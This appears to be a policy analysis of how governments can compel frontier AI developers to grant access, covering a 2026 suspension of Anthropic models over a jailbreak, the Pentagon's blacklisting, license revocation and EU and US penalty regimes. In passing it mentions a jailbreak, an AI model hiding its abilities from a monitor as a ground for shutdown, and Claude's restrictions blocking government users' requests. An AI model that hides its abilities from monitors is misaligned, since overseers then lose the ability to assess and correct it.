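On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

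Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially its concerns about foreigners. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again and announced no new check on nationality. The officials were probably more concerned about the safeguards than about who was using the model, and used export law because it was their quickest tool.

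### What Anthropic promised

Along with the return of Fable 5, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the government's evaluators while they test.
- It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its reports on hackers and other threats before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June 2 order created.
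- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and supply a significant amount of computing power.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The existing work was testing before release, which the company had done with the government for nearly two years. Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The new proposals would expand that work with wider early access, dedicated teams and more computing power. Anthropic also wrote that its staff would work beside evaluators in future, though they may well have given less formal help of this kind before.

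These promises are useful, but they concern the product much more than the company. An evaluator with early access can find out what a model does, but can't read the company's internal messages, look through its training records or interview employees who have doubts about a release. The NRC's resident inspectors have that kind of inside access, and so, within limits, does the METR team that Anthropic admitted in October.

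The promises are also voluntary. Anthropic set no minimum period for the government's tests and no penalty for failing to keep its promises. It called on Congress to write such rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

### The cost to customers and allies

Unlike Standard Chartered, Anthropic was not publicly traded, so there was no share price to show how much investors thought the order would cost it. The company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggested that the risk of another shutdown could create uncertainty about the sale. That gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly, largely separate from the two weeks' revenue.

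The suspension took Mythos away from security teams that had just begun to use it. About 200 organizations had access through Project Glasswing, and many were using the model to look for flaws in their software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser who had worked in the Biden White House, said that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers fully adopted such models, and that the order shortened it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

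On June 14, more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order. They argued in their letter, described by SC Media (2026), that Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese models were only months behind. Two critics found this inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some of the signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. The criticism is fair, but it weakens only the argument about Mythos, since anyone could use Fable 5.

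Foreign politicians saw the suspension as a warning about relying on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. If other governments respond by buying from non-American developers, American companies will bear much of the cost for far longer than the 18 days the suspension lasted.

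Some critics thought the order would also discourage cooperation with government testers. A lawyer told Bloomberg Government that a developer would have little reason to collaborate if it thought the tests were inaccurate but could still lead to such drastic action. The concern is reasonable, especially since Amazon went to Anthropic first and the matter escalated only after Jassy spoke to officials. A company that expects the same treatment may ask its partners to keep their findings private.

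### OpenAI's preview and the August framework

OpenAI, the next developer to release a leading model, cooperated more readily. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for about 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The administration allowed a broad release on July 8.

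OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and accepted it as the fastest way to a general release. But its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

The suspension of Anthropic's models may explain why OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had just seen the government act against a rival. An unnamed person had predicted to Axios on June 13 that companies "will not screw with the White House". But the suspension can't explain why OpenAI began working with the administration on the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that work began before the order against Anthropic.

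In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June 2 order but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, called the framework "voluntary" in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It objected mainly to the secrecy, which would let an administration favor a friendly company or an allied political group without anyone finding out.

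Kessler's testimony in July supports the center's description. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. He was thus using the suspension as a threat to obtain access, though officials had begun it for another reason.

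Secrecy weakens that threat. The law on Chinese auditors worked partly because everyone could see what counted as a refusal and what the consequences would be. Developers may have read the August framework, but Congress and the public can't tell whether a company has broken it, so an administration could ignore a refusal without embarrassment.

### Why the ultimatum failed and the order worked

Anthropic rejected the ultimatum and then obeyed the letter within five hours. It may have thought the officials were bluffing, but there is a simpler explanation under the model of refusal. The officials had told the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and it couldn't build a fix in 90 minutes. It could comply only by withdrawing the models, which was roughly what would happen if the government carried out its threat. Suppose that losing the models would cost Anthropic $1 billion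 either way, and that it put the chance of an order at 90%. Refusing would then have an expected cost of $900 million, compared with $1 billion for complying, so the company would do better to refuse.

A demand for access would have been more likely to succeed. Letting inspectors read files and talk to staff would normally harm a developer much less than losing its best model for weeks, so even a moderate chance of suspension could persuade it to agree. But officials hadn't demanded that kind of access, and Anthropic was already letting the government test its models. The case is therefore not evidence of how a developer would respond if it had something to hide.

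The suspension probably helped produce the commitments of June 30. Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's cooperation on future releases in the same letter that partly restored Mythos 5. But Anthropic might have offered most of the same things anyway. It had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach in the June 2 order, and days before he received the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models.

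The government could also impose this sanction without doing much damage. The two models had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built products around them. Customers complained, but most could go back to what they had been using the week before, because Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals stayed available. The same order would have done far more damage a year later, and a company with models that well established has more reason to doubt that the government would issue it.

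Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk, further complicated the threat. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. A developer that thinks officials are punishing it for an old dispute has less reason to give them access, because it may expect the punishment to continue whatever it does. The quick end to the controls should have reduced that fear a little.

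The suspension also suggested that the government was not willing to hold out for long. Japan's regulator kept TEPCO's plant idle for more than two and a half years. But three days into the suspension, Rozenshtein observed that both sides wanted to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A developer with enough money and several older models to sell might decide that it could wait out a ban.

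## What revoking a leading AI company's license would cost and whom it would reach

No government has shut down a leading AI developer, and American developers have no license that could be revoked. Revocation would go much further than the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. A developer that lost its license would have to withdraw everything it sells and stop its research, and its suppliers would lose one of their largest customers.

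### Users and business customers

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the number has probably grown since. Most of them could switch to a rival chatbot within minutes. Losing their saved conversations and getting used to a slightly different assistant would inconvenience them but would hardly be a public emergency.

Businesses would have more trouble switching. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by September 2025, and many of them connect its models to their own software. A programmer can often switch that software to another company's model in an afternoon. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so the customer has to rewrite its instructions and test the results. Its security staff may also have to approve the new supplier.

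Many large companies have already done some of the work of adapting to other models. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said they used at least five models, up from 29% a year earlier. The survey also found that switching was getting harder, because companies were increasingly using models as agents, which carry out long series of steps, and were reluctant to redo their instructions and safeguards for a new model.

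Unlike an airline trying to replace Boeing, a software company that wants to replace Claude can sign up with another supplier, such as OpenAI or Google, the same day. Moving many customers at once would be harder because every answer from a model takes computing power. If OpenAI lost its license and several hundred million people left ChatGPT in one week, its rivals would probably not have enough spare chips to serve them all. OpenAI's data centers would have plenty, but a rival would first have to rent them and install its own models. Until then, customers could expect slow service, usage limits or higher prices.

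### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The best evidence on replacing a leading developer comes from the US Department of Defense's dealings with Anthropic. Under a contract signed in July 2025, Claude became the first leading AI model approved for classified government networks, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

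In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth ordered military contractors and their partners to end any commercial activity with the company. If he could have enforced that order, it might have hurt Anthropic almost as much as losing a license. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in Anthropic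 and also supply the military. Together, they also provide much of the computing power Anthropic needs to train and run its models.

The formal measure was much narrower. In letters dated March 3, the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, the first time it had applied that label to an American company. According to Mayer Brown, the designation covered only the department's own procurement, including contractors' work for the department. Contractors could still use Claude for their other business, and under one of the laws they could request waivers for individual programs. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

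McNamee, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude meanwhile remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, which the defense contractor Palantir built to help commanders find targets and decide which to strike first. The department had declared Claude a security risk but still relied on it in combat because no replacement was ready.

### How long the replacement took

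A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The hard part was everything people had built around Claude. Staff had to disconnect each use separately, the new model had to pass security reviews, and experienced users had to learn to watch for different mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

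In March, the head of one government contractor estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. The department was quicker. On September 10, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Maven had moved months earlier, and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which expired on September 2.

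Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so one would expect him to say this. But even if the new models are a little worse, the speed of the move suggests that an ordinary business could switch sooner, because classified networks are among the hardest places to install new software.

Other suppliers were eager for the work, which helped the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by May 1 the department had signed agreements with seven companies, including Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". With several suppliers, it could exclude any one of them with much less disruption to its own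 work, so its next threat should be more credible.

Anthropic knew the deadline and refused despite the threat. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). However, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up two restrictions it considered essential, so complying would have been a much bigger concession than admitting inspectors normally is.

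Advance notice, like the Pentagon's six months, can make closure far less costly for the public. In an invented example, closing a developer overnight would cost its customers $1 billion in the first week, and half of those still without a replacement would find one every four weeks. The interruption would cost them about $6.3 billion in all. With 26 weeks' notice and the same pace of switching, only about 1% would still lack a replacement on closing day, and the cost would fall to about $70 million. These figures leave out the work of switching, which customers would have to pay for either way, and the shortage of chips if everyone moved at once.

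The company would still lose nearly everything, so six months' notice makes revocation more likely without making it much less frightening. But notice has drawbacks for the regulator. The company gets time to find a sympathetic judge or politician. Customers would start leaving on the day of the announcement, and many wouldn't come back even if the company gave way and kept its license.

### Two courts, two rulings

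Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because the laws behind them provide for different kinds of review. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them. She accepted that the department could stop using Claude and switch suppliers, but asked "whether the government violated the law when it went further" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2026). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

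Judge Lin ruled in August that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A government's dependence on a company can therefore weaken a sanction in court as well as in politics.

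A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

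The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. A government can stop buying a product much more easily than it can stop everyone else from buying it, which is what revocation would require. But a licensing law that listed refusal of access as a ground for revocation would give officials a far better legal case than Hegseth had for his order to contractors.

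### Investors, lenders and the too-big-to-fail argument

Closing OpenAI would hurt many companies that had broken no rule. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) estimated OpenAI's spending promises at more than $1 trillion and warned that its troubles could put other companies and investors at significant risk. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers. If OpenAI lost its license, Oracle would have to find new customers while still paying its lenders. Other AI developers want the chips, so Oracle would probably find some, but perhaps at lower prices.

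The phrase "too big to fail" comes from banking, where governments have rescued large banks because their collapse would ruin others. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of its data centers. David Sacks answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Marketing AI Institute's *Is OpenAI Already Too Big to Fail?*. He added that the country had at least five major developers of leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI didn't want a government guarantee.

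Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama and now advises OpenAI part-time, also rejected a rescue, saying in an interview reported by TechStory that AI companies are "not banks". When one bank fails, frightened depositors may withdraw their money from healthy ones, whereas if ChatGPT shut down, its customers would move to competitors. Losses could still spread through the companies that borrowed to build for OpenAI, but more slowly than in a bank run.

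Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the matter is far from settled, because AI developers keep growing and still benefit from seeming too big to fail. That seems right. Besides improving its chances of a bailout, a developer that convinces officials that the economy depends on it also makes them less willing to revoke its license.

Sacks's refusal of a bailout is weak evidence that he would let a regulator close OpenAI. Officials can blame a company's managers when it runs out of money, but if they revoked a solvent company's license, they would be responsible for the lost jobs and unpaid loans, and people would know they could have prevented those losses by backing down.

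### The lead over China

Officials who see AI as a race with China would worry that closing a leading company would give up part of the American lead. The loss would be limited because the United States has other leading developers, and most of the closed company's researchers and chips would go to them. Unfinished training runs and half-tested ideas would be harder to pass on, and new employers would need months to put the researchers to good use.

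Those months could matter if Chinese developers are only months behind, as the security experts who opposed the June suspension argued. The loss would be greatest if the company was well ahead of its American rivals, but that is also when a regulator would most want to know what was going on inside the company. The loss would grow if foreign customers replaced an American model with a Chinese one.

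### Training, release and internal use

The effect of revoking an AI company's license would depend on whether the license covered training a model, releasing it to the public, or using it inside the company.

| Forbidden activity | How a regulator would notice a violation | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone could see that the model was on sale | Train new models and use its best one internally |
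| Training | A large run takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of power, often in rented data centers | Sell and use the models it already has |
| Internal use | Through computer logs, inspectors or a tip from an employee | Sell its existing models and train new ones, though with more difficulty |

A ban on release would be the easiest for regulators to enforce, and it would hurt the company's revenue at once. But it wouldn't stop the company from using models internally, which is the work inspectors may most want to see. Developers use their newest and most capable models internally before customers get them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Employees use these models to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a serious fault in one could affect its successors. If the company never releases a model, outsiders may not know it exists.

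A release ban could even speed up this internal work for a while, because chips that had been used to serve customers would be free for research. The company would eventually need money, but investors have backed a developer without a product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without having released one.

Revoking a license that covered all three activities would close this gap in principle. The regulator could enforce the revocation by ordering cloud companies to stop renting computers to the developer, which would end any large training run. Enforcement would be harder against Google, which owns its data centers and could hide a modest amount of internal use among its other work. The effect on Google would also depend on which part of the company held the license. If the AI division held it, Google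 would survive revocation and could move the staff elsewhere in the company. If Google as a whole held it, revocation could threaten a search engine and an email service that had nothing to do with the refusal.

### Departing staff, relocation and the weights

Employees who left a company after it lost its license would take their knowledge with them. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had said it would hire them. He returned as CEO within days. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor.

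If OpenAI lost its license, much of its research team could be working together at Microsoft within weeks. This would reduce the revocation's harm to the public, but it would let the managers who had refused the inspectors continue the same research under another company's license. American bank regulators can bar individuals from banking, and an AI regulator would need a similar power over the people responsible for a refusal.

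Moving the company abroad would be harder than moving its staff. Manus, which makes an AI agent, left China for Singapore in 2025, but it had built its product on other companies' models and had no large data centers. A leading American developer would need a new supply of chips, which the US government could try to block with export controls. The government could also forbid the company to send its model weights abroad, which is the use of export law with the strongest legal support, but it couldn't stop researchers from emigrating with what they remembered.

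The weights would need protection after the company closed. They fit on a few hard drives, and a thief could copy them without anyone noticing. The people who guard them would be looking for new jobs just as the danger of theft rose. Creditors might also want to sell the weights. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. Like the owner of a closed reactor, the AI company could keep a limited license, which would let it store and guard its weights but not use them or develop new ones.

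### Running the models without the company

Another company could keep the developer's existing models available while customers looked for replacements. This is technically realistic because other companies already host leading developers' models. Amazon and Google run Claude for their cloud customers, and Palantir hosted it inside secure military networks. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and has rights to them until 2032 under an agreement announced in October 2025.

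Even so, a regulator would need to arrange several things before a dispute began:

- a legal power to take over the weights and the software that runs them
- an up-to-date copy of both, stored where the company couldn't delete it
- enough chips, which would probably mean taking over the company's leases
- people who can monitor misuse and update the safeguards
- a ban on training successors, and a date when the service ends

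A substitute operator would find the safeguards hardest to maintain. Even Anthropic, which had the people who designed Fable 5, needed almost three weeks to fix the model's safeguards in June. A substitute would have to hire some of those people or withdraw the riskiest functions. But it wouldn't have to run the model for long, because customers would soon move to rivals' newer models, whereas a reactor may have to run for decades.

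Compensation could undermine the threat. The government may not have to pay a company whose license it revokes for good reason, but it would probably owe the owner fair payment if it took over the model weights. If a court based that payment on the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026, no regulator could afford it, and the owners would have little to fear. If the court instead awarded only the value of a few months' use of aging models, the owners would lose nearly everything. Because the outcomes differ so much, the law would have to settle in advance how to calculate the payment. It would also have to stop an investor such as Amazon from running the models on the old owners' behalf.

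For a regulator that wants access, a takeover has one advantage over simply closing the company. Whoever took control of the company's computers could give officials the records it had refused to hand over, though finding the right ones would be slow without willing employees.

### Would a government go through with it?

American officials have shown they are willing to harm a leading developer. In 2026, they removed Anthropic from the military's suppliers and then briefly cut off its newest models, over disputes unrelated to refusing inspectors. The Pentagon replaced most of its classified use of Claude in about six months, on some of the most demanding networks in the country. A regulator could give other customers the same six months to switch, let Amazon run the existing models in the meantime, and expect rivals to hire the staff. If granting access would cost a company valued at $965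 billion only $2 billion, its board should agree to it once it thinks the chance of revocation is above about 0.2%. After 2026, few boards could be sure the chance was lower.

But the Pentagon was deciding only for itself, and it had a budget and many contractors to help it switch. It still used the product in a war while trying to remove it. Revocation would force hospitals, banks and small businesses to switch at the same time, and they would compete for the same chips. Officials might also disagree among themselves. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A company facing revocation would have months to exploit such disagreements, and it would know that the regulator could choose a fine, a cap or a suspension instead. Its customers will also find it harder to leave as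 they hand more of their work to AI agents.

The second argument is stronger for OpenAI or Google, and a threat to close either one suddenly over a dispute about files is hardly believable. A threat of phased closure is more believable for a smaller developer with several close rivals, and just plausible for Anthropic. The difference depends mostly on whether customers can switch to another developer, which governments can influence. If public agencies and hospitals followed the Pentagon's new policy of using several models, they would make revocation more credible than a tougher statute could.

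## Penalties for refusing access in AI laws and bills

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States lets a government shut down a developer for refusing to admit inspectors. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access, while California and New York haven't given their officials a right to inspect. Most bills in Congress would either fine developers for refusing or not punish them, and would let officials stop a model only if it is dangerous. The exception is Senator Josh Hawley's bill, which would forbid a developer to release a model until it handed over what officials had requested.

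None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers of the most advanced models had a year to start complying before the Commission could enforce their duties. That year ended on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that its delays wouldn't directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers.

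A dispute over access would go through these steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission asks the developer for documents or information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts under Article 92. Its decision specifies the access it needs and a deadline.
3. If the developer refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond and can see the evidence against it.
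4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can impose the same fine for incomplete or misleading answers, which are a common form of partial obstruction.
5. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

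The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let officials demand access to the model's weights and the computers it runs on, along with "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. But the AI Act doesn't entitle officials to question employees or work in the developer's offices, so a team like METR's at Anthropic would still need the company's consent.

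The fine may also be too small. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1.5 billion, so if access would cost it $2 billion, as in the model of refusal, paying the fine would be cheaper. The fine doesn't grow with each day of delay, and the Commission would have to repeat the procedure to punish a second refusal. By contrast, under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can owe up to 5% of their average daily turnover for every day they resist. For the same developer, the maximum would be about $6.8 million a day, or $2.5 billion a year.

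Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The procedural rules let the Commission act faster, by keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must find an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Refusing access would be an apparent breach, but it wouldn't establish an urgent risk. The Commission could argue that it can't rule out a danger the developer won't let it examine. That might persuade a court if the model had already caused harm, but the argument would be weak if the model had no record of harm. A developer that ignored an order to withdraw its model would ordinarily face another fine.

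Developers also have some reason to doubt that the Commission would go that far. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the planned staff and budget of the EU's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. A large fine on an American company could also start a trade dispute. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion.

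### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

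Neither of these laws provides for inspectors, so a developer can break them by staying silent or lying, but not by turning an inspector away. New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which got Standard Chartered to accept a monitor by threatening the bank's license. The department doesn't license AI developers, so it can't make the same threat to them.

### The FRONTIER Act

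Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists it as H.R. 9925, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

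The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, computer systems and staff, and its work would cover models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time and describe any material limit on what it had seen. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

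These terms deal with partial obstruction much better than the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The Commerce Department and the attorney general could also read the full report on request, so Anthropic could not have withheld the missing parts of a verifier's study from either of them. The terms would not have helped Liam Byrne's committee in London.

If a developer refused access, the verifier could refer the matter to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme. One of them would have to sue before a court could fine the developer up to $1 million a day for each violation and order it to comply. A judge could count ten refused requests as ten violations or as one.

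The court order is a stronger sanction than the fine. A developer that defied it would be in contempt, and the judge could set fines without regard to the $1 million limit. In 2023, a federal judge fined Twitter for delaying its response to a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. The fine started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, and Twitter owed $350,000 by the time it handed over the records, three days late. Prosecutors in that case already had a warrant, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the attorney general would first have to win an order, which could take months.

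The bill would also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mostly covers the company's owners and contact details, and a developer that never filed one would owe $10,000 a day. Although this requirement resembles a license, the bill doesn't let officials cancel a statement as a punishment. The only licenses it would let the government revoke are the verifiers'.

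The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Violating the order would cost up to $10 million a day per violation, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

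Refusing access isn't a ground for an emergency order. A verifier that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but a verifier without access would struggle to discover one. A developer hiding such a risk might therefore prefer to pay $1 million a day, because letting the verifier in could get its best model suspended.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal agency from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through these emergency orders. That would make the June 2026 letter to Anthropic harder to repeat, though officials could still claim another purpose, such as keeping technology from China.

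The bill would bar states from requiring developers to pass an independent safety assessment before releasing a model, or to give assessors access. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause. States could not make access a condition of a license, and the bill would not offer a federal license instead.

### Other bills in Congress

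Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents, including a loss of control, at least ten deaths, and a model hiding its own abilities from a monitor. A company hiding its records wouldn't count as such an incident. The bill, H.R. 9917, was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

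Under the bill, the department could subpoena documents and testimony. After a hearing, it could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million if the developer had violated the rules on emergency orders. The lower limit would probably apply to refusing a subpoena, though the bill doesn't address this directly. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue. After a shutdown order, officials would have to verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, but the developer wouldn't have to admit them in ordinary times.

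Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and let it ask developers for their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy an advanced system until it complied, and would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The ban's severity depends on what counts as deployment. The bill defines the term to include selling a system or providing access to it, so a court might apply the ban to models already on the market. One unanswered request could then make it illegal for OpenAI to keep ChatGPT running, and the harm to the public would make the threat hard to believe. If the ban applied only to new releases, customers would keep the models they had, and officials would be much more likely to enforce it. In either case,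 the company could still use its models internally, because deployment means giving access to someone outside the company.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would come closest to creating a license. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban systems that surpass human abilities and pause work on other systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules, and companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell such systems, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

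*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes the "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate or evade the bans and pauses, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained the corporate penalty as dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The summary doesn't list refusing inspectors as an offense, but the department could presumably make access a condition of its charters. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

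Senate leaders have been negotiating a milder bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design models that prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wants developers to work with government experts on testing, but the negotiators had not published the text by mid-September, so the penalty for refusing is unknown.

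| Instrument | What triggers the sanction | Sanction | How long it lasts | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: fine | Refusing information or access, or misleading officials | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | One payment | EU courts can cancel, lower or raise it |
| EU AI Act: interim measure | Apparent breach and an urgent risk | Can include keeping the model off the EU market | No stated limit | EU courts |
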